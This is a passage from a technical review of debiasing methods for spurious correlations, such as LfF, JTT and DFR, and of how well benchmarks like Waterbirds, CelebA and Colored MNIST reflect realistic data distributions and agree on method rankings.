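All four labels are closely tied to sex, but only lipstick and heavy makeup are common enough to form a diagonal. Kuang and colleagues found a natural diagonal between heavy makeup and sex, even though the two do not match closely, since 39% of people wear heavy makeup and 58% are women. Heavy makeup would fail their relative criterion at a threshold of 0.5, but a visible diagonal needs only a majority on each side, and about two thirds of the women wear heavy makeup.

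### Attributes with many values

The proofs cover only two labels and two attribute values, so they don't apply directly to the ten-digit Colored MNIST. In that dataset, each color covers 10% of the images, yet when 95% of examples are aligned, every color has a magnitude of about 2.4 nats and prevalence is 1. This is possible because ten values can all be rare and strongly biased, whereas if an attribute has only two values and one is rare, the other must be common.

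Part of the argument still applies. A label's share at each attribute value can differ from its share in the whole dataset, but these differences add up to zero when weighted by how common each value is. An attribute value that covers most of the data can therefore change the label shares only a little. In MultiNLI, for example, the absence of a negation word lowers the share of contradictions by only about 3 percentage points. Attributes such as objects in a photograph or words in a text often have a "none of these" value that covers much of the data, which keeps prevalence low however many other values there are.

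Whether extra values make strong bias more likely also depends on the number of labels. *On the Entropy of Couplings* (Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk, 2013) shows that an attribute can fully determine a two-valued label only if the shares of some subset of its values add up to the share of one label. An attribute with more values has more subsets, so a match is more likely. In Adult, subsets of the three races have combined shares of 5%, 10%, 14%, 86%, 90% and 95%, none of them near the 24% of people with the higher income. An attribute with hundreds of values, such as a detailed job title, would almost certainly have a subset that comes close.

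A benchmark diagonal requires more with ten labels than with two, because each label needs its own attribute value with about the same share. This takes nine separate matches (the tenth follows because the shares add up to one), compared with one in the two-by-two case. A designer who assigns one color to each digit gets all nine by construction. In collected data, they would have to come from a close link between labels and attribute values, for example if each animal lived in a different habitat and photographers took equally many pictures of each.

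## Do methods that succeed on benchmarks work on more realistic distributions?

Often they don't. Several methods that beat ordinary training when the association between label and attribute is strong do worse than ordinary training when it is weak or limited to a few examples. The clearest failures are among methods that need no attribute labels. These methods are attractive because few datasets record the attribute, but they have to infer which examples go against the association, and that inference can depend on the association being strong, as it is in the benchmarks.

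### Training a biased helper

Kuang and colleagues point out that most of these methods train two models. The first is a helper meant to rely on the shortcut, and its mistakes indicate which examples to emphasize when training the main model.

Nam and colleagues call their version Learning from Failure (LfF) and train both models at the same time. The helper minimizes a generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the helper assigns to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes −ln p, the ordinary cross-entropy that most classifiers minimize. For larger q, each example's influence on training is p^q times what it would be with ordinary cross-entropy. If q is 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. The helper therefore learns mostly from examples it already fits well, which early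 in training tend to be the ones that follow the shortcut.

The main model minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, but with a weight on each example:

W = helper loss / (helper loss + main loss)

Suppose the main model has a loss of 0.5 on each of two waterbirds. The helper has a loss of 0.05 on the one pictured on water and 3 on the one pictured on land. The weights are then 0.05/0.55 = 0.09 and 3/3.5 = 0.86, so the bird on land counts almost ten times as much.

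DisEnt, a later method, is also designed to separate the features of the shortcut from those of the label. It then swaps these features between examples to create more training examples that go against the association.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021) first trains the helper, an ERM model, for a limited number of steps. The training examples that the helper misclassifies form an error set. The main model then trains on a dataset that includes each example in the error set λ times and every other example once. If the error set were exactly the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds and λ were 50, the exceptions would make up 72% of the new training set instead of 5%.

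JTT depends heavily on when the helper stops training. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) explains that the error set approaches the whole training set if the helper trains too briefly and becomes empty if the helper trains too long. The original JTT tunes the stopping point and λ by worst-group error on validation data, so it needs attribute labels for tuning, though not for training.

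### Why neutral examples lose their weight

A helper is useful if it learns the shortcut and little else. That is plausible when nearly every training example follows the shortcut. In COCO, however, about 92% of the examples are bias-neutral when sex is the label and a skateboard is the attribute. The helper can't reduce its loss on this majority by using the skateboard, so it learns the label properly.

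The helper's loss on neutral examples then becomes small, and these examples get little weight in the main model's training. Kuang and colleagues argue that this wastes the most useful part of the data, since neutral examples show what the label looks like without interference from the shortcut.

The formula for W also limits how far the main model can correct this. The weighted loss of an example is

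W × main loss = (helper loss × main loss) / (helper loss + main loss),

which is always smaller than the helper loss. If the helper loss on an example is 0.05, that example adds less than 0.05 to the main model's objective, however badly the main model does on it.

Reducing all the weights equally would only slow training. The larger problem is probably that high weights also go to examples that are hard for the helper for reasons other than conflicting with the shortcut, such as sloppy handwriting or a wrong label. JTT has a milder form of this problem, since neutral examples that the helper gets right still count once. But when most of the data are neutral, many of the examples the helper gets wrong may be neutral too, and JTT then upweights hard or mislabeled examples that have nothing to do with the shortcut.

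### Testing on other distributions

Kuang and colleagues tested this explanation on the ten-digit Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. They varied how many attribute values were linked to a label and the agreement, our term for how often a linked value appeared with its own label.

In the strong distribution, every color has its own digit and the agreement is 0.98, as in existing benchmarks. In the sparse distribution, which resembles COCO, only one color is linked to a digit, again with an agreement of 0.98. In the moderate distribution, which COMPAS inspired, all ten colors are linked to a digit but the agreement is only 0.5. The unbiased distribution has no links. The magnitudes and Cramér's V below follow from these recipes if all digits and all colors are equally common:

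| Distribution | Linked colors | Agreement | Aligned | Conflicting | Neutral | Magnitude of a linked color | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 0.98 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 3.20 | 0.98 |
| Sparse | 1 | 0.98 | 9.8% | 0.2% | 90% | 3.20 | 0.33 |
| Moderate | 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Unbiased | 0 | – | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0 |

The next table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting test examples, or average accuracy for the unbiased distribution, which has none:

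| Distribution | Colored MNIST, ERM | LfF | DisEnt | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 48.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 36.0% |
| Sparse | 85.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 55.9% | 47.7% | 52.5% |
| Moderate | 91.1% | 68.4% | 73.9% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| Unbiased | 94.1% | 70.2% | 75.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |

LfF and DisEnt beat ERM only in the strong distribution. They did worse in the other three, even on the conflicting examples they are supposed to help with. On Colored MNIST, LfF was 17 points better than ERM in the strong distribution and 27 points worse in the sparse one.

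The results for neutral examples support the explanation. In the sparse version of Colored MNIST, ERM classified 90.3% of them correctly and LfF only 63.7%. Kuang and colleagues also tracked the weights during training and found that neutral examples had low weights.

But LfF also lost 23 points in the moderate distribution, where Kuang and colleagues count every example as aligned or conflicting, so neglecting neutral examples does not fully explain the problem. When color indicates the right digit only half the time, the helper has to learn the digits to reduce its loss any further, and its mistakes no longer identify the conflicting images.

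Even in the strong distribution, LfF was less accurate than ERM on aligned examples (57.2% vs. 99.6%). Most of this gap doesn't show up in overall accuracy on the standard test set, because only a tenth of its images are aligned.

### Making the helper worse at the task

Kuang and colleagues propose a fix called Debias in Destruction (DiD). In the helper's training examples, they destroy the feature that defines the label, so the helper can learn only the shortcut. The main model still trains on intact examples. For digits and objects, they cut each image into patches and shuffle them, which destroys shapes but leaves colors and most kinds of image damage. For hair color in CelebA, they convert the photographs to grayscale, and for text, they shuffle the words.

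On Colored MNIST, the repair raised LfF's accuracy on conflicting examples from 58.0% to 90.5% in the sparse distribution and from 68.4% to 91.0% in the moderate one. On unbiased data, it raised average accuracy from 70.2% to 93.2%. ERM reached 85.2%, 91.1% and 94.1% on the same three measures, so the repaired method beat it only on conflicting examples in the sparse distribution. In that distribution, the repaired method's average accuracy was slightly lower than ERM's (89.1% compared with 89.8%).

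Results were less encouraging on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The repaired LfF scored 54.8% in the sparse distribution and 62.0% in the moderate one, both just below ERM, and only 57.3% on unbiased data, over 10 points below ERM. In most of these cases the repair mainly recovers accuracy that LfF had lost, so someone who suspects that an association is weak would do about as well with ERM.

The gain also depended on the destruction settings. In the sparse version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, patches of 8 by 8 pixels raised LfF's average accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%. None of the other eight settings that Kuang and colleagues tried, including different patch sizes and covering the center of the image, raised it above 55.8%.

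Choosing a good transformation requires knowing which feature defines the label and being able to destroy it without destroying the attribute. This is easy for digits and colors, but harder for chest X-rays with sex as the attribute, because shuffling patches would probably hide much of what distinguishes men from women. It is also unclear what to shuffle in a tabular dataset like Adult.

### How realistic are these distributions?

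Kuang and colleagues describe the moderate distribution as low in both bias magnitude and prevalence, but this doesn't fit the threshold of 0.1 they use elsewhere. With an agreement of 0.5, every color has a magnitude of about 0.37 nats, so the prevalence at that threshold is 1, compared with 0.15 for COMPAS.

The sparse distribution has a similar problem. Its nine unlinked colors almost never occur with the linked digit, so each has a magnitude of about 0.29. Prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is therefore again 1, although Kuang and colleagues treat these colors as neutral. At a threshold of 0.5, prevalence is 1 for the strong distribution, 0.1 for the sparse one and 0 for the moderate one, which matches their descriptions. Cramér's V is also higher for the sparse and moderate distributions than for any collected dataset with a published value.

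This weakens the claim that the tests imitate particular collected datasets more than it weakens the conclusion about LfF. Adult and CheXpert fall between the moderate and unbiased distributions. On Colored MNIST, LfF scored more than 20 points below ERM under both of those distributions, so it is unlikely to do well when the strength of the association is between the two.

The models are a bigger reason for caution. Kuang and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers for Colored MNIST and a small image network, trained from scratch, for Corrupted CIFAR-10. They also kept the default settings from the original papers rather than retuning each method for each distribution. Better tuning might have reduced the losses, although tuning a method for an unknown attribute is hard.

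Low prevalence cannot explain every failure either. In the same study, LfF reached a worst-group accuracy of 50.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 56.5% for ERM, even though prevalence there is 1 at a threshold of 0.1.

On three collected datasets, Kuang and colleagues tested JTT instead, with mixed results for worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | JTT with the repair | Group DRO, with attribute labels |
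|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |

JTT helped on two of the three datasets but failed on MultiNLI, where only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points but lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%. These results show that helper methods can work on collected data. However, if the default settings came from *Just Train Twice*, they were chosen using attribute labels.

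### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

The broadest comparison is from 2023, when Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets. They trained over 10,000 models, mostly image networks and language models that are small by today's standards. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated it three times.

In their hardest condition, nobody had attribute labels for either training or validation, so they chose settings by accuracy on the worst label. Methods that normally balance groups could balance only the labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in this condition for the datasets whose Cramér's V we gave earlier:

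| Dataset | Cramér's V | ERM | LfF | JTT | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 69.1% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 0.31 | 57.6% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 74.1% |
| MultiNLI | 0.25 | 66.4% | 57.3% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.15 | 68.6% | 62.2% | 64.9% | 68.7% |
| CheXpert | 0.03 | 41.7% | 13.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| MIMICNotes | 0.01 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 84.0% |

LfF did better than ERM on Waterbirds but worse on nine of the other eleven datasets. The remaining two were MIMICNotes, where LfF gained 3.6 points, and CXRMultisite, where it matched ERM. This pattern agrees with Kuang and colleagues' results but comes from different data, larger models and settings chosen separately for each dataset.

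The last column reports the best method for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, so it overstates what a user could expect from any one method. Even with this selection, the improvement over ERM was 20 points on Waterbirds but only 0.1 on MIMIC-CXR, and the MIMIC-CXR gain is well within the variation between runs.

The Waterbirds figure may also be inflated. It comes from deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer of an ERM model, usually on held-out data. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so any method that retrains on it benefits from that balance, even without background labels. A related method that retrains the last layer with balanced labels reached 76.3%.

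The largest gain was on CheXpert, where ERM's low worst-group accuracy probably comes from the rarity of healthy X-rays. Retraining with balanced labels corrects for this. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%, but as far as we know it did not remove any reliance on race or sex.

Yang and colleagues examined this difference directly. They sorted the datasets by their main kind of shift and split each network into a part that extracts features and a final classifier. They then trained each part with either ordinary or balanced data. Relative to ERM, average worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

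| Main kind of shift | Balanced training of features | Balanced training of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation: label and attribute associated in training only | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance: some attribute values rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance: some labels rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization: some attribute values absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

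Rebalancing the classifier helped more with rare labels than with spurious correlations, and it did almost nothing in datasets where the main problem was rare or missing attribute values. A rise in worst-group accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a method reduced the model's reliance on a shortcut. On data with a rare label, the method may only have made the model predict that label more often, which also tends to lower precision.

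### Newer tests on clinical data

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same methods on two tabular clinical datasets. GRACE is an international registry of patients hospitalized with acute heart problems, and MIMIC-IV contains records from intensive care. The groups involve age and sex in GRACE, and race and gender in MIMIC-IV.

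Without group labels, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3% on GRACE, compared with 91.3% for LfF and 67.2% for JTT. Automatic feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that an ERM model predicts poorly, reached only 52.7%. On MIMIC-IV, all four methods scored between 72.1% and 74.2%. The method that Gourabathina and colleagues propose scored higher on both datasets, with 94.2% on GRACE and 78.2% on MIMIC-IV, but its lead over ERM on GRACE is smaller than the variation between its runs.

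This fits the earlier pattern, since the paper describes some of these groups as underrepresented rather than strongly tied to the outcome. The paper also covers images and text, but many of its ERM, JTT and DFR figures there are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so only the clinical results are clearly new evidence about the older methods.

Those results were also unstable. LfF scored 91.3% on GRACE when no group labels were available, 87.5% when the researchers tuned it with all the groups, and 39.7% with age groups alone. A method whose score changes this much with tuning is hard to judge from one study.

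JTT's results on the usual benchmarks also varied a lot with the experimental setup. Gourabathina and colleagues list 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA when its developers could tune it with attribute labels, while Yang and colleagues obtained 71.2% and 48.3% without them. The lack of labels may not explain the whole gap, because Yang and colleagues lost less than 2 points on average across all their methods when they chose settings by performance on the worst label instead of the worst group.

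Even with attribute labels, tuning is difficult if the smallest group is tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept the same strong association in the validation data as in the training data, which many benchmark designers avoid. They found that the validation data then had too few minority-group examples to choose settings reliably. They tested neither LfF nor JTT, and all their associations were very strong, so the study is better evidence about small samples than about weak associations.

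### Newer tests with pretrained models

Models pretrained on large datasets may already have learned good features for the label, which leaves less for a debiasing method to fix. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they used larger and more varied pretraining datasets.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a similar trend on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which both the background and a nearby object are associated with the type of car. The researchers kept each pretrained model fixed and removed unwanted information from its features before classification. On the strictest measure, which covers the background and object shortcuts together, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 83.9% with CLIP, but only from 80.7% to 83.9% with DINOv3, a newer image model. The training images were the same, so the difference between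 the 45-point and 3-point gains came from the choice of model, though each figure is from a single run.

One experiment in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) comes close to testing a method on collected data with a sparse association. It swaps the usual label and attribute in CelebA, so sex is the label and hair color is the attribute. Based on the training counts given earlier, blond hair then has a bias magnitude of 0.55 nats and other hair colors have 0.01, so prevalence at 0.1 is 0.15, the same as in COMPAS. The paper's debiasing method raised worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4% but lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%. On Waterbirds with a vision transformer, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.1% to 89.1%.

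Sparsity may not be why the gain on the swapped task was small. ERM already classified over 90% of the worst group correctly, perhaps because sex is easy to recognize in a photograph, so there was little room to improve. But a user would face the same trade-off whatever the reason.

Methods that do use attribute labels show a similar contrast. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) penalize a pretrained network for relying on features that vary with the attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% with ERM to 91.2% with their method on Waterbirds, and from 62.6% to 91.4% on CelebA. It rose only from 82.6% to 86.7% on the MetaShift cats and dogs, where the exceptions are much more common. Two of the methods they compared against scored 89% to 91% on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell below ERM on MetaShift, which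 suggests that the ranking of methods may differ between benchmarks.

None of these studies varies prevalence in collected data while holding everything else fixed. New methods are also still tested mostly on familiar benchmarks. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) includes Waterbirds and BAR in its tests, and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and Colored MNIST. There is even less evidence for pretrained tabular models. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports finding no earlier method that adapts TabPFN, a widely known model of this kind, to changing group proportions without group labels.

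Pretraining does not remove the need for such methods. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo et al., 2025) tested six pretrained models on X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the image and which models can use as a shortcut. All six models did worse on patients without a drain, who are often still waiting for a diagnosis. This shortcut occurs in real medical data and affects current models, but the study did not test whether any of the debiasing methods above would fix it.

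## Do different benchmarks agree on which method is best?

Benchmarks often favor different methods, but noise in the published rankings exaggerates the disagreement. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) correlated the worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues across methods for each pair of benchmarks. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

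The table shows some of these accuracies when methods had attribute labels for both training and validation. CRT and ReWeightCRT both retrain the last layer of an ERM model. CRT samples rare cases more often, and ReWeightCRT gives them more weight. MMD trains a network to produce similar features whatever the attribute.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 37.6% |
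| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 23.7% |
| CRT | 79.7% | 87.2% | 43.3% |
| ReWeightCRT | 78.4% | 87.2% | 23.3% |
| MMD | 83.9% | 24.4% | 40.7% |

Across all 19 methods, performance on Waterbirds has a correlation of −0.15 with performance on NICO++ and 0.38 with performance on CelebA. Each figure depends heavily on a single method. Removing DFR raises the NICO++ correlation to 0.18, and removing MMD raises the CelebA correlation to 0.70. With 19 methods, a correlation between about −0.46 and 0.46 is also compatible with no relationship. The results therefore show that Waterbirds is a poor guide to NICO++, but they do not show that methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

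### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is very noisy. The benchmark has 360 combinations of class and setting, each with at most 50 test images, so one image changes a group's accuracy by at least 2 points. Some groups must have fewer than 50 images, because a few methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50. CRT and ReWeightCRT, two variants of the same idea, were within 2 points of each other on Waterbirds but came first and last on NICO++.

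Bell and colleagues also retrained the methods, choosing settings on validation data. For the condition in the table, Yang and colleagues had chosen settings by accuracy on the test set, which favors settings that do well there by chance. After retraining, the best method on NICO++ was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. It scored 37.8%, barely more than the 36.7% it had in the earlier results, where only three methods did worse. The best method on Waterbirds also changed, from DFR to LISA, which blends pairs of training examples.

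DFR's reversal also disappears without attribute labels. It was then the best method on both benchmarks, with 38.0% on NICO++. This may be because DFR balances the data it retrains on, and balancing 360 groups may leave very few images in each, while balancing only the 60 classes leaves more. DFR's accuracy also depends on the pretrained network. With attribute labels, it ranged from 0% to 40% on NICO++ across the 11 networks that Yang and colleagues tried.

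Tuning can add further disagreement. Delzer and Bender found that the best settings for the correction method RR-ClArC did not carry over from one dataset to another. On one dataset, Follicles, validation accuracy did not reliably predict test accuracy even with correct group labels. With group labels from an automated tool, choosing a model by validation accuracy was little better than choosing at random.

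Rankings can conflict even within one dataset when the metric changes. On CelebA, MMD had the lowest worst-group accuracy but the highest worst-class precision, at 90.1%. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy, but its worst-class precision was only 63.2%. Bell and colleagues therefore define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric.

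### Three tests of a benchmark

The usual response to conflicting benchmarks is to average over them. Bell and colleagues object that benchmarks may measure different things, only some of which matter for spurious correlations. They propose that a benchmark should first pass three tests:

- **Ordinary training must fail on some group.** They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups. It is 23.6 points on CelebA and 12.7 on Waterbirds, but only 0.7 on ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on unfamiliar backgrounds.
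- **Methods must get different scores.** The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods is 13.9 points on CelebA, 5.3 on Waterbirds and 2.2 on ImageNetBG.
- **Similar benchmarks must rank methods alike.** Agreement between two benchmarks should weaken as they become less similar.

Earlier work on ERM partly motivated the first test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for handling data from new sources, such as a new style of image. On seven datasets, carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best specialized methods. If ERM has no particular weakness on a benchmark, those methods have no weakness to correct there.

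ImageNetBG fails all three tests, but its failure on the first is hard to interpret. The version that Bell and colleagues used has no background labels, so its groups are the object classes. Similar accuracy across classes doesn't rule out that ERM fails on certain backgrounds.

The first two tests also have no fixed cutoff. The MetaShift cats-and-dogs dataset passes the second with a spread of 2.95 points, not far above ImageNetBG's 2.2. A gap between groups also doesn't have to come from a spurious correlation, since some groups may just be harder to classify.

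### Measuring how much an association matters to a model

The third test requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues use a statistic, K, that compares two models with the same architecture. One is an ordinary ERM model, and the other is trained with each example weighted by N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56 ≈ 86, and a landbird on land gets 4,795/3,498 ≈ 1.4. All four groups then have the same total weight, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

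K is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio for the worst group in the test set:

K = log [P(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | images, ERM model)]

Suppose the ERM model gives a waterbird on land a 20% probability of being a waterbird, and the reweighted model gives it 75%. That image contributes ln(0.75/0.20) = 1.32. This equals the value of K for Waterbirds, if K is an average over test images, as the size of the published values suggests. A K near zero means that reweighting makes little difference to predictions for the worst group, and a negative K means that it makes them worse.

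The table compares K with Cramér's V. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so these new benchmarks have the same V as Waterbirds. The other values of V come from Yang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Cramér's V | K |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Citybirds | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.41 | 0.18 |
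| CelebA | 0.31 | 2.39 |
| MultiNLI | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| NICO++ | 0.20 | −0.47 |
| CivilComments | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| CheXpert | 0.03 | 1.35 |

The first three rows are the clearest evidence that a frequency table is not enough. Citybirds places the Waterbirds birds on urban or rural backgrounds, which are also easy to recognize. In Animals vs. Plants, the attribute is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier using features from a pretrained network could tell animals from plants but identified the continent no better than chance. A model can therefore hardly use the association between label and continent, even though it is as strong in the table as the association in Waterbirds.

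How easily a model learns the label matters as well. Suppose a model could see only the attribute. It would give waterbirds on land a 1.6% probability of being waterbirds after ERM training and 50% after reweighting, so K would be ln(0.50/0.016), or about 3.5. For blond men in CelebA, the same calculation gives 3.2. Actual models also use the bird or the hair, which lowers K to 1.32 in Waterbirds but only to 2.39 in CelebA. The association therefore affects the model trained on CelebA much more, although we would expect similar values from the two frequency tables alone, with Waterbirds slightly higher.

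Bell and colleagues checked K by altering datasets. K rose in both Waterbirds and CelebA when they strengthened the association between label and attribute. In Waterbirds, K fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, because the backgrounds became less useful as a clue, and rose when they added noise to the birds. Neither kind of noise changed the mutual information, because the counts stayed the same.

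The strength of the association therefore matters when everything else is constant, but other differences between datasets can outweigh it. Among the seven image benchmarks in the table, the correlation between V and K is only 0.02. The sample is small, and three of the benchmarks share one frequency table by design, but there is no sign that a stronger association reliably goes with a higher K.

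### What else affects K?

CheXpert has almost the same K as Waterbirds, although its V is close to zero, again probably because healthy X-rays are rare. Reweighting the groups also balances the labels, so K rises whenever the worst group has a rare label. A model that learned nothing from the X-rays would give "healthy" a probability of about 10% with ERM and 50% with reweighting, so its K would be ln(0.50/0.10) = 1.6 even if illness were unrelated to race or sex.

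The scores of different methods support this explanation. CBLoss, which gives more weight to rare labels, was the best method on CheXpert in Bell and colleagues' experiments, with a worst-group accuracy of 75.1%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, CBLoss reached 74.0% without information about race or sex, far above ERM. On CheXpert, K seems to measure mostly the difficulty due to a rare label, although Bell and colleagues call it the task difficulty "due to spurious correlation".

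NICO++ has the opposite problem. Some combinations of class and setting never appear in its training set, so reweighting has no examples of them to upweight. If one of these combinations is the worst group, K will probably be low no matter how strong the associations in the training data are.

K is also low for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The label is one of 42 kinds of object and the attribute is the region. Image models do worse on photographs from outside the West, but the low K suggests that an association between objects and regions is not the main reason. The reason may instead be that the same kind of object, such as a stove, looks different in different regions. Bell and colleagues therefore question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are a good way to reduce this gap.

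Computing K requires group labels, and errors in those labels make K less sensitive. K also depends on the model. Results changed little when Bell and colleagues replaced simple reweighting with group DRO (the two versions had a correlation of 0.97) or changed the learning rate or batch size. But they tested only one image model, ResNet-50, and one language model, BERT. A model that already recognizes birds well on any background could have a much lower K for Waterbirds.

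### Do similar benchmarks agree more?

Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's correlation with the others against the difference in K and fitted a line. For each unit of difference in K, the correlation falls by 0.41 for Waterbirds and Citybirds, 0.34 for CelebA, 0.33 for CheXpert and 0.15 for MetaShift. The slope is close to zero for MultiNLI, ImageNetBG and Animals vs. Plants, all of which they judge to have failed the third test. Animals vs. Plants should fail, because its association was meant to be useless to a model.

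The conclusion about MultiNLI is less certain. Bell and colleagues warn that K is not comparable between image and text models, so they exclude CivilComments when they use K to choose a benchmark for a new dataset. But the third test compares MultiNLI with all the other benchmarks, nearly all of which contain images. Each line is also fitted to only about ten points, so one unusual benchmark could change its slope.

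Even very similar benchmarks can have different winners. LISA came first on Waterbirds and simple reweighting came first on Citybirds, although both benchmarks were built from the same script and have the same K. LISA led by only 0.3 points on Waterbirds (87.0% to 86.7%), and reweighting led by 2 points on Citybirds. Across the 11 benchmarks in the study, eight different methods came first at least once.

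A more stable finding is that Group DRO, CRT, simple reweighting and resampling rarely do badly. All had high median worst-group accuracy and varied relatively little between benchmarks. These methods had attribute labels throughout, so they may not be as consistent on data without them. Passing the tests also doesn't settle whether a benchmark is acceptable. CelebA passes all three, but Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it because its binary gender labels reinforce views that could harm people who don't fit those labels.

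### Fairness methods on tabular data

Rankings are also unstable for methods meant to reduce differences between demographic groups. Simson and colleagues tested seven of these on the FairGround corpus, with logistic regression as the baseline. Two of the methods change the training data, four change the training process, and one sets a separate decision threshold for each group. They trained the baseline and all seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with five random splits of each, for a total of 5,440 models.

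They used two measures of accuracy and two of fairness. The fairness measures were demographic parity difference, which is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts the favorable outcome, and equalized odds difference, which they define as the same gap among people whose true outcome is favorable. They then subtracted the baseline's score from each method's score.

Three methods tended to rank well: learning fair representations, which re-encodes the data to hide the sensitive attribute; grid search reduction, which trains many models with different weights; and adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model if a second model can infer the attribute from its predictions. But their rankings varied a lot, and no method was consistently best. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often gave up much accuracy for fairness.

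Part of this instability may again be noise. Many of the changes from the baseline were no larger than 0.01, and when methods differ this little, their order is largely chance. Simson and colleagues assembled 22 datasets, adding one at a time, so that each new dataset had a negative average correlation with those already chosen. Some of this disagreement may also be due to chance, because random rankings are negatively correlated about half the time and the procedure deliberately picked the datasets that disagreed most.

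The choice of datasets can still determine which methods look useful. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the three most common fairness datasets, three of the seven methods never came first on either fairness measure, so someone who tested only on these datasets would have no reason to pick those methods. Across all 44 datasets, each of the seven came first at least once. That doesn't show that the three methods are better than they seem, because a method has more chances to come first among 44 datasets than among three.

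To explain these differences, Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict each method's effect from properties of the data. For equalized odds difference, one of the most important properties for most methods was how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. This is similar to one component of K, how easily a model can learn the attribute. Differences in base rates mattered for only some methods. The joint distribution of labels and attributes determines the base rates, so it explains part of the disagreement between datasets, but the methods' effects also depend on properties that can't be calculated from a table of labels and attributes.

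The random forests can't establish how large each part is, because they show which properties help predict a result, not which ones cause it. For adversarial debiasing, for example, the shares of yes-or-no and whole-number columns were more important for prediction than the predictability of the attribute. These shares could affect training, but they could also simply identify the source of the data. Many of the 136 combinations share a source, so a random forest that can identify the American Community Survey by its column types can predict how a method will do there even if those column types don't affect the result. Testing the forests on sources left out of their training data would be stricter.

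## Which distribution should a model be tested on?

The right test distribution depends on what the test is for. A test set in which label and attribute are unrelated shows whether a model still works when the association no longer holds. A test set with the same proportions as the deployment data shows how often the model will be right in use. The best model on one test set can be a poor choice on the other. When the attribute is sensitive, choosing between the test sets is partly a moral decision.

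### Balanced and natural test sets

Background is unrelated to bird type in the Waterbirds test set. CelebA's official test set keeps the natural skew, with blond men in only 180 of its 19,962 images.

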